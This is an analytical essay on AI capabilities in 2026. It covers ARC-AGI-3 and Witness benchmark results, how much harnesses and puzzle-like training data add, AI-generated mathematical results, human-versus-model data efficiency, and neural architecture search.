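OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the design of their strongest models. The evidence that the architecture has stayed nearly the same therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers release the weights and usually a technical report. The closed models may contain architectural changes that the companies have not disclosed.

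The training changed far more. Meta trained the largest of its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion. It attributes Llama 3's gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3 without changing the architecture, mainly by adding RL on problems with checkable answers. Labs also change the RL tasks and rewards from one model to the next, and the closed labs rarely disclose them.

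### A test without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level on first sight.

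*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, scores each completed level by dividing the human number of actions by the model's number and squaring the result. If a typical successful human needed 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions, so a completed level scores at least 4% in practice.

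On this scale, a model that completed only the first level of every game, at human speed, would score 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, equivalent to completing the first level at human speed in about four of the 55 games in the test set. The models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.1% and 0.4%.

ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, both models often identified what single actions did but failed to combine the observations. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring to copy a target picture. The models also misidentified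 new games as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.7 confidently settled on a wrong theory, whereas GPT-5.5 sometimes named the right idea and then moved on to others.

These errors resemble those of the network that tells cows from camels by the ground they stand on. Many possible rules fit a few frames of an unfamiliar game, and the rules the models inferred depended on the games in their training data.

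The scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on the private games with two kinds of harness. A harness is the software that passes a model its inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other kind uses the company's own software features to preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

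| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | before March | 0.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

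The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results that ARC Prize published on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but the gap between that figure and the model's standard score implies that it comes from the harness that preserves reasoning.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that had to learn each game in context because its weights were frozen. The model invented a shorthand for its notes and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers after the verbs stood for coloured mechanisms. With a harness that preserved its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

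ARC Prize found that a model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person, so low scores come mostly from levels the model never works out. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even where they succeeded. The models' efficiency is a strong result by the test of how fast a system acquires a new skill. The result cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Counting actions leaves out pretraining, which Chollet's definition would count as experience.

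### How much does the harness add?

The two columns of the table differ by up to 48 points, although the weights are the same. Some harnesses contain human knowledge of the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that researchers developed on three public games and then tested on others. On a version of one game it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, and on another the model scored 0% with or without it.

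Preserving a model's own reasoning is different, because it adds no knowledge of the games. OpenAI complained that the official ARC-AGI-3 test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move. The model scored 38.3% with its reasoning retained and older context summarised, compared with 7.8% on the official test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores may not come from the same games, since the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* implies only a threefold gain. Chollet replied that general settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the benchmark.

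Preserving a model's reasoning between moves seems right for judging what a trained network can learn. Human testers kept their memories between moves, and a network with frozen weights that loses its reasoning has to rebuild its picture of the game from its notes. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with extended reasoning switched off. For comparing models from different months, however, the standard harness is safer. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%. On that basis, scores still rose about eightfold in two months.

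### Did the models train on similar puzzles?

A high score on ARC-AGI does not require a general system. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with only 75 million weights that solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in the benchmark's first version, with two attempts at each. Its designers trained it from scratch on ARC data in about four hours on a single graphics chip. They built the puzzles' two-dimensional layout into the network, so people supplied much of the inductive bias.

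ARC Prize's competition for open-source systems shows how far specialised preparation can go. The best score on the second version of the benchmark was 24% in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI without internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

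The large commercial models may have had similar preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, with numbers standing for colours. The model's chain of thought called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is ARC's code, although the prompt gave neither the code nor the benchmark's name. The report also explains how a lab could do this preparation on a large scale. A model generates similar puzzles, attempts them, checks the answers with a program and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a new one may require little adaptation.

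ARC-AGI-3's private games are harder to prepare for because they differ from the public ones, but their general format has been public since March 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after that. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's gain.

*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the models on a different family of games. The player draws a path across a grid from a start to a goal, and hidden rules determine which paths count. When the player submits a wrong path, the game highlights the cells that broke a rule. The test has 17 private games of 20 levels each, and a run ends at the first level the model fails to solve. Scoring follows ARC-AGI-3's method, and the human baseline comes from the researchers' colleagues, who did not know the rules. The first five levels mostly teach the rules,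 and the later ones require more planning.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Witness, first five levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 22.8% | 1.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20% | 36.4% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.6% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 23.0% | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 27.6% | 11.3% |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the score rose twentyfold on ARC-AGI-3 but by only a third on the first five levels of Witness. The ARC score for Opus 4.8 comes from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose eightfold on ARC-AGI-3 and by a fifth on the same Witness levels. Fable 5 did worse than Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 but better on the opening levels of Witness. We would expect this pattern if some of the ARC gains came from training on similar games.

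The last column weakens that reading. Over all 20 levels, Opus 5 scored about five times as high as Opus 4.8 and solved twice as many levels. The models therefore improved a good deal on Witness too, but a score based on the opening levels misses most of that improvement. The harnesses also differ. Ning and colleagues gave every model the board as text, a record of its recent attempts and a memory for its theories, so being bad at reading grids or keeping notes hurt an older model less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Better note-keeping would then produce a larger gain on ARC-AGI-3, even without special training on puzzles.

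Ning told The Decoder that Opus 5 had named the hidden rules of one conventional Witness puzzle before making a move, but had scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one weak game could be an isolated lapse, since Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. According to The Decoder, Ning later accepted that Opus 5's gains were broader than one kind of puzzle, though they were much smaller on Witness.

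Despite the ARC gains, the Witness scores are low. The best model, Fable 5, completed fewer than five levels per game on average. To find out why models fail, Ning and colleagues gave some of them the rules. On eight public games, Opus 5's score on the first five levels rose from 59.9% to 97.8%, so its main difficulty was discovering the rules. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 8.0% to 10.1%, so it could make little use of the rules. Training this small model by RL on 22 other games raised its private score only from 2.1% to 5.4%. These tests did not include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which may do much better.

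### New mathematics

Mathematics gives a different kind of evidence, because a model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. A standard method sorts the possible links by price and adds each in turn unless it would close a loop. Sorting a billion links takes about 30 comparisons per link, and this number grows with the network. The new algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time is proportional to the number of links.

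Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. As Aaronson reported that month, the three researchers wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had "entirely generated" the main ideas, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

The number of results makes it implausible that they all rest on overlooked papers or lucky guesses, though a single result might. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Specialists know the literature on such famous problems well, so an answer is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the training data.

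djbinder found no support for the suspicion that the models mostly search for counterexamples, which can be done by trying many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Faisal also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with Claude.

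These results show that language models can do more than repeat what they have read. They do not show that the models can work without the knowledge in their training data, since a new proof usually combines known methods, as human proofs do. They also do not measure how efficiently a model learns. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, roughly 100 years of work for one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

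### Checkable and open-ended tasks

In mathematics and ARC-AGI-3, unlike in much other work, a computer can tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that current reasoning models can automate a field if their training covered it well and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is right.

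A checker supplies a reward for RL during training, and during use it turns a small chance of success into a large one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, then 5,000 attempts have over a 99% chance of producing at least one correct answer, which the model can find with the checker. Without a checker, it would have about five correct answers among the 5,000 and no way to identify them.

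The gap is hard to measure because the tasks on one side of it have no agreed score. Mathematics is only partly checkable. A program can check a finished proof, but it can't determine whether an unfinished line of attack is promising, so the models have to judge that themselves. However, people had already posed the problems in djbinder's list and decided that they mattered. Faisal reports that ARC Prize drew the same lesson from the year's mathematics, namely that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them.

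ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence. It plans a fourth version of its benchmark for early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as applying known ones.

### Separating the architecture from the data

Scores on the same standard test rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. If the closed models are transformers much like the open ones, this is strong evidence that the architecture did not keep earlier models from learning unfamiliar games. The harness results support the same conclusion without any assumption about how the models differ, since the same weights scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the surrounding software. A low score in March was therefore poor evidence of a permanent limit. The results do not show that the transformer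 is the best available design, because nobody in these tests trained a different architecture with the same data and computing power.

The record is much less informative about fixed data. Different companies chose the data, RL tasks and rewards for Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and the models probably differed in size too. The format of the test also became public in the time between them. Any of these differences could account for much of the gain, so we can't tell from the results what the data of early 2026 would have produced with a larger network or a longer training run. The competition results don't isolate the effect of fixed data either. ARC Prize's accounts of earlier contests credit test-time training, in which a system keeps adjusting its weights on the examples in each new puzzle, so gradient descent gets new data during the test.

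A cleaner experiment would train the same network several times, with and without puzzle-like games in the data and the RL tasks, and then test every version on private games from several families. This would show how much the ability to discover new rules depends on having practised similar discoveries. Only companies with very large budgets could run the experiment on the strongest models, but others could run a smaller version on open models.

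## Does human learning show that something is missing?

People also learn unfamiliar games quickly, despite having encountered far fewer words than a language model trains on. Some researchers infer that the usual way of building models lacks something people have, which might be knowledge that evolution built into the brain or a better way of learning.

### How large is the gap?

The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, made a rough estimate that a person hears or reads between about 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. The upper limit assumes a talkative home, where a child hears up to about a million words a month (240 million in 20 years), and regular reading, which adds about 10 million words a year for 10 to 15 years. The lower limit assumes that a child hears only about 100,000 words a month and doesn't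 read.

If we count each token as a word, Llama 3.1 405B's 15 trillion training tokens are about 37,000 times the upper limit and 500,000 times the lower one. Even at the upper rate, a person would need 750,000 years to get through that much text.

A child who hears very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. In 2023, according to Michael Frank, language models trained on human amounts of text produced incoherent sentences at best and showed no in-context learning.

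Michael Frank considers three explanations: evolution, children's ability to see and touch the things that words refer to, and conversations in which adults simplify their speech and respond to what the child does. Sight alone can't be the answer, since people born blind become fluent speakers. Researchers have trained language models on the kind of language children hear and found that it was not uniquely valuable as training data. This suggests that children's advantage comes from learning more efficiently, not from better text. But a model that reads such text doesn't take part in the conversation, so the experiments provide little evidence about the value of interaction.

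### What can a genome hold?

Evolution had far more data than any one child, but it could pass on only what fits in a genome. *A critique of pure learning*, by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), compares the genome's capacity with the information needed to specify the brain's wiring. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it holds about 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a list of 100 trillion connections would take about 3,700 trillion bits, or about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome.

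Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't affect small animals such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table of which pairs connect takes about 91,000 bits, and the worm's genome holds about 200 million. The human genome is too small for such a table of the human brain, so it has to contain rules for wiring instead. A single rule, such as "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", can specify a grid of any size.

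The bottleneck still leaves room for a lot of innate knowledge. Six billion bits could hold the plain text of about 1,250 long books. Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents.

Natural selection should strongly favour abilities that are present at birth. Zador compares a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth with one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. If each animal faces ten tasks a day and the second species improves steadily, the first species fails about six times in the month and the second about 78 times. If each failure carries a 1% risk of death, about 94% of the first species and 46% of the second survive the month, although adults of both species perform equally well.

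*Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* (Grimmer, 2026) gives a formula for this kind of risk. If any failure can be fatal, the logarithm of the chance of surviving childhood is a sum over the whole period of learning. Selection therefore favors a good start and fast learning as well as the final level of skill.

### Networks grown from a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues later tested the idea in simulations (*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, 2024). A small network represents the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the weights. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle.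 For handwritten digits they did this 500 times.

The table shows how well the rebuilt networks classified new images before any further training. Networks with random weights get about 10%.

| Images | Compression of the weights | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten classes | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

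A short set of rules can therefore encode a lot of skill. But on the photographs, the rebuilt networks learned no faster than ordinary ones. They started at a higher level and then followed the same learning curve.

Compression did not always help with new tasks. A network rebuilt from the digits "genome" learned to classify clothing more slowly than one with random weights. But when the researchers reused the first layer of the photograph network to classify pictures of house numbers, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after about 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Compression also helped a simulated running animal. Without it, the animal often learned to tumble along or slide on its back, which earned a good score but worked badly when the researchers increased gravity by 50%. With compression, it ran normally and adapted faster. Here compression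 seems to have removed tricks that suited only one environment.

The compression in these experiments is much smaller than the factor of 600,000 for the human brain. Each cycle also wrote learned weights back into the "genome", and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that animals don't inherit what their parents learned.

A 2026 simulation by other researchers removed that shortcut. In each generation, the researchers trained the networks by gradient descent and then scored them. The best networks passed on the weights they had *before* training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favoured networks that could learn the task, whether or not they could do it before training.

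After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks could balance a pole for only about 5 of 1,000 time steps, no better than untrained ones. They also performed badly at the start on a second task, which linked items such as a canary with attributes such as flying. But evolution had made them learn this second task faster. After 4,000 generations, a network mastered it in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for a network that had not evolved.

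With 100 networks per generation and 100 passes for each network, the outer loop used about 40 million passes to save each learner about 1,450. An outer loop like this reduces total computation only if tens of thousands of descendants benefit, as they do in nature. The networks were also small, and the faster learning was measured on the same task used for selection. The result shows that an outer loop can improve learning itself, but not that the improvement is general.

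### Knowledge or a way of learning?

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that children are born with a capacity for language that guides them to the grammar of the speech they hear. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, hold that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, each shaped by a problem our ancestors repeatedly faced, such as spotting cheats. On these views, children need little data because they are born with much of the knowledge they would otherwise have to learn from it.

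Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. In an answer to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes wrote that evolution was "mostly designing a within-lifetime learning algorithm", along with the brain's layout and its system of rewards. Byrnes's essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that trains a network, learning during a lifetime to training, an adult's abilities to the trained network, and evolution to the engineers.

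The essay also argues that engineers will design the learning algorithm themselves. Automatic search works best for programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but rest on simple principles. If Byrnes is right that they are simple, the bottleneck is no obstacle, since a simple algorithm easily fits in a genome.

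Byrnes wrote the essay when GPT-3 was recent, and expected that a network with frozen weights would not be enough for general intelligence. A person who meets two facts that seem to conflict can work out an explanation and build on it for years, while a frozen network loses the explanation once it leaves the context. GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 with frozen weights weakens this argument for tasks that fit in a context, but does not show that such a network can keep what it learns.

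In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company SSI, offered a way to tell whether human skill comes from innate knowledge or from better learning. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to prepare animals for seeing and moving, so human skill at those tasks may come from innate knowledge. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn them reliably from few examples, Sutskever argues, people may "have just better machine learning, period".

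Recent results do not refute this claim, because it concerns learning, not performance. A model can prove theorems that no mathematician could and still have needed vastly more text than a person does to learn mathematics. The argument rules out innate knowledge of programming, but it leaves open whether mathematics draws on older abilities, such as a sense of space or quantity. People also wrote textbooks and chose notation to suit human learners.

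Sutskever suggests that part of the difference may be a value function, an internal sense of whether things are going well. A teenager learning to drive notices a bad turn at once, without waiting for a grade at the end of the lesson. Evolution may have built this sense into our emotions, in which case our better learning would be partly innate. Sutskever thinks a model could achieve the same results without one, but more slowly. He also allows that neurons may compute more than researchers assume. If so, the brain's advantage would come partly from computing power.

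Grimmer objects that standard training is not a fair test of these views. It starts with random weights and a learning rule that people wrote, then adds huge amounts of data, which builds in the assumption that learning matters more than innate structure. Grimmer would instead let an outer loop choose the starting weights and the learning rule, to see which kind of adaptation works better.

Grimmer also estimates how much language was available to human evolution. At 20,000 words a day, an unbroken line of parents and children would have taken in 730 billion words over 100,000 years. That is about a twentieth of Llama 3.1's training text, but the two figures are hard to compare. Parents pass on genes, not the words they heard, and those genes survived partly because of how well their carriers used language. Evolution also acted on many family lines in parallel.

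### Which part of training resembles evolution?

If pretraining corresponds to childhood, language models look far less efficient than human learners. But if it partly corresponds to evolution, it is fairer to compare an adult with a model that has finished pretraining.

| | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of learning in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Engineers writing the training code | Training |
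| Zador | Training | Training |
| Karpathy | Pretraining, as a crude substitute | Later training, such as RL |
| Amodei | Partly pretraining and RL | Partly pretraining and RL, partly in-context learning |

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, set out the third view in *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 conversation with Patel. He regards a zebra's ability to run after its mother minutes after birth as built in rather than learned. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate internet text to reach a useful starting point. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution" and its products "ghosts" rather than animals.

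Patel objected that the genome is far too small to hold anything like a model's weights. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 6.5 trillion bits, roughly 1,000 times the capacity of the human genome. Evolution therefore seems to have passed on a way to acquire knowledge, while pretraining stores the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed, but answered that pretraining both fills the weights with facts and builds general procedures, including those behind in-context learning. Karpathy suspects that the facts hold models back by encouraging them to rely on memory, and would like to remove most of the facts and keep a "cognitive core".

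In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei calls the difference in data a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. Models begin with random weights, while a brain begins with regions already connected to the senses and muscles, so pretraining has to do some of what evolution did for people. Amodei places in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. As evidence that pretraining produces an efficient learner, he says that trained models adapt very well within a context of a million tokens. That is about as many words as a child in a talkative home hears in a month.

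Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects the premise that the others accept. In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, he said that animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trying things out, and that nobody shows them the correct action. Language models learn what a person would say, which he considers different from learning what will happen in the world. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, just as methods that scale with computing power have overtaken methods built on human knowledge.

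Patel replied by citing the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but considers such copying a thin layer on top of trial and error. Karpathy's objection is stronger on the question of data. A squirrel also starts with what evolution gave it, so its quick learning does not show that an algorithm starting from nothing could learn as quickly. The mathematical results of 2026 do not settle the disagreement, because the strongest models combine imitation in pretraining with trial and error in RL.

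### What would tell the explanations apart?

Human learning proves that a general learner can develop from less than half a billion words, given a human genome, body and upbringing, but it does not prove that a transformer trained on trillions of tokens cannot become one. Aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. They cannot dive into the water to catch a fish, as Zador points out, but they can still fly. Zador concluded in 2019 that only a machine structured much like a brain could match human abilities. Language models are not built like brains, yet they have since come much closer to human abilities than his conclusion would suggest.

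Inefficient learning does become a limit where data are scarce. A new employee learns how a particular firm works in a few months, and no trillion-token record of that firm exists. A model can do the same only if pretraining on vast amounts of data has made it able to learn new things from few examples. Researchers could measure this by teaching people and frozen models a skill invented after the models' training and counting the examples each needs. If successive models trained by the same recipe need fewer and fewer examples until they match people, then Amodei is right that the puzzle doesn't matter. If the number levels off well above the human one, even with more data and larger networks, then something is missing.

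ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra did well, is a partial test of this kind, but its games are short. Tests of skills that take people months to learn would show whether a model can keep building on what it learns after its context fills up.

A different experiment could show whether people learn efficiently because of their knowledge or their learning algorithm. Michael Frank points to the BabyLM challenge, in which entrants train models on 10 million or 100 million words. Because the amount of data is fixed, any gain must come from something else, such as the architecture or the learning rule. Grimmer objects that the word limit accounts for childhood but not for the evolution that preceded it. Grimmer would restrict only the inner loop's data and give the outer loop as much as it needs.

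Researchers could combine the two proposals by evolving a starting network, compressing it to 6 billion bits or fewer, and training it on human amounts of data. They could then test it on old skills, such as recognising objects, and on recent ones, such as programming, that played no part in the outer loop. Fast learning on only the old skills would support Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby, while fast learning on both would support Byrnes and Sutskever. The closest that existing simulations come to this test is the move from photographs to house numbers, but both of those tasks involve recognising images.

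## What does searching over architectures add?

Evolution shaped the layout of the brain as well as its starting connections. Engineers do something similar with architecture search, in which a program trains many network structures and keeps the ones that score best. Gradient descent still sets the weights of every candidate, so the search is an outer loop around ordinary training.

### How a search works

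If a network has 20 places for a component and eight components to choose from at each place, the space of possible designs holds 8²⁰, or about a billion billion. A search can train only a few hundred or a few thousand of them, so it needs a good way to propose candidates. Random search picks each component at random. Evolutionary search copies one of the best designs so far, swaps a component and trains the result. In recent searches, a language model reads the earlier results and writes the code for the next design.

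Training every candidate in full would take too much compute, so the search estimates each design's quality by training a small version of it or by stopping its training early. It then retrains the most promising candidates for longer or at a larger size, and selects the best one.

Choosing the highest-scoring architecture can produce an apparent gain that isn't real. Suppose 100 designs are equally good, but luck in training and testing typically moves each score by half a point. The best of the 100 scores will then be about 1.25 points above the average. A fair test of the chosen design therefore uses tasks that played no part in the search.

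### Early searches and the case for random search

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le showed in 2017 that a network trained by reinforcement learning could design image classifiers as good as the ones people designed. Their search trained 12,800 networks and used up to 800 graphics chips at once. The best design had an error of 3.65% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 0.09 points lower than the best comparable human design. In 2019 Esteban Real and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks to evolve an image classifier that set a record on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The same year David So and colleagues evolved a variant of the transformer that translated as well as the large version of the original transformer with 38% fewer weights.

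These results were not necessarily due to the search method. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar reported in 2019 that random search did at least as well as ENAS, a leading method, on the two standard benchmarks. A year later, Antoine Yang and colleagues compared eight methods on five datasets and found that many of them barely beat the average design drawn at random from the same space. The people who defined the spaces had already filled them with good components, so almost any combination worked well.

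Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, found the same thing in search spaces built by a language model, where evolution and random search each did better on three of six tasks. The choice of space mattered far more than the choice of search method. On a task made from tiles of small photographs, random search had 11.3% error after 160 tries in the language model's space, but 69.1% after 1,000 tries in a much more general one. Better training settings explain part of that gap, but a general space also contains far more bad designs.

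### Language models as designers

Jeong and colleagues' system, AgentNAS, divides the work between a language model and a conventional search. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes up to eight designs at a time and reads the results before proposing more. When the designs stop improving, or after 160 designs, the model divides its best network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. An evolutionary search then tries up to 160 combinations.

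The system beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, which ranged from recognising images to predicting the outcome of chess games. Most of the gain came from the language model's proposals. On the tiled photographs, its first design had an error of 69.6%. Tuning only the training settings cut this to 57.2%, while changing the architecture as well cut it to 11.2%. The gains from proposals then levelled off, and on several tasks switching to evolution did better than using the same budget for more proposals. Over ten repeats on six tasks, the evolutionary stage gave a significant improvement of one to two points on three tasks, while the average error rose slightly on the other three.

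These are small tasks with limited data, where a well-chosen structure can supply much of what the examples leave out. The searches closest to language models have produced much smaller gains.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe the largest of these searches, ASI-ARCH, which looked for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention summarises the earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size, so the computation only doubles. The search started from DeltaNet, a linear attention design.

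Language models proposed each design, wrote its code, fixed errors and recorded what they had learned. They could draw on notes from about 100 research papers. Each design's score gave equal weight to its training loss, its benchmark results and a language model's opinion of its elegance, efficiency and novelty. The search used about 20,000 GPU-hours in three stages:

| Size of network | Training tokens | Designs tested | Designs that passed |
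|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights | 1 billion | 1,773 | 1,350 |
| 340 million weights | 1 billion | about 150 | 105 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 15 billion | 5 | final test |

Xu and colleagues count the 105 designs as advances on the state of the art for models of their size. The best of the final five improved on DeltaNet by 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong human-designed architecture. The next table shows where the gain came from.

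| Average accuracy | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76% | 44.74% | 51.04% |
| Mamba2 | 56.47% | 44.61% | 51.38% |
| Best design from the search | 57.28% | 44.99% | 52.01% |

The best design gained 1.52 points on the tests that had guided the search and 0.25 on the new ones. The average gains across all five finalists were 0.77 and 0.29. Xu and colleagues take these positive gains on both sets as evidence that the improvement is real, but we would also expect the drop if some designs were selected partly because they scored well by chance. The comparison also gave every design the same number of tokens, not the same amount of computation. The five finalists trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory.

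Most of the search's ideas were borrowed. When Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the source of every component, it attributed about 52% to the research papers, 38% to the system's own experiments and 10% to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, under 7% of components were classified as original.

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, ran a search with stronger models and controlled for computation by training designs that needed more computation per token on fewer tokens. They set up 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile in a different field, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems. The agents started from GDN2, a later relative of DeltaNet, and took turns proposing designs over 80 rounds, and 63 designs were tested.

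The winning design adds a second memory to GDN2. One memory is shared and stores information that is useful regardless of the current token's query, while the other stores answers to particular queries. When the network makes an error, the shared memory adjusts first, and the other learns only from the remaining error. An earlier version used the opposite order, which one agent reversed after seeing that it had weakened retrieval.

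At 1.3 billion weights, the new design beat GDN2 by 1.9 points on common-sense questions, 0.4 on finding facts planted in a text and 0.9 on more realistic retrieval. In the smaller networks used for the search, its retrieval score had risen from 28.9% to 50.0%, but on the full retrieval test, where the model had to write out its answers, the same small network improved only from 25.8% to 29.8%.

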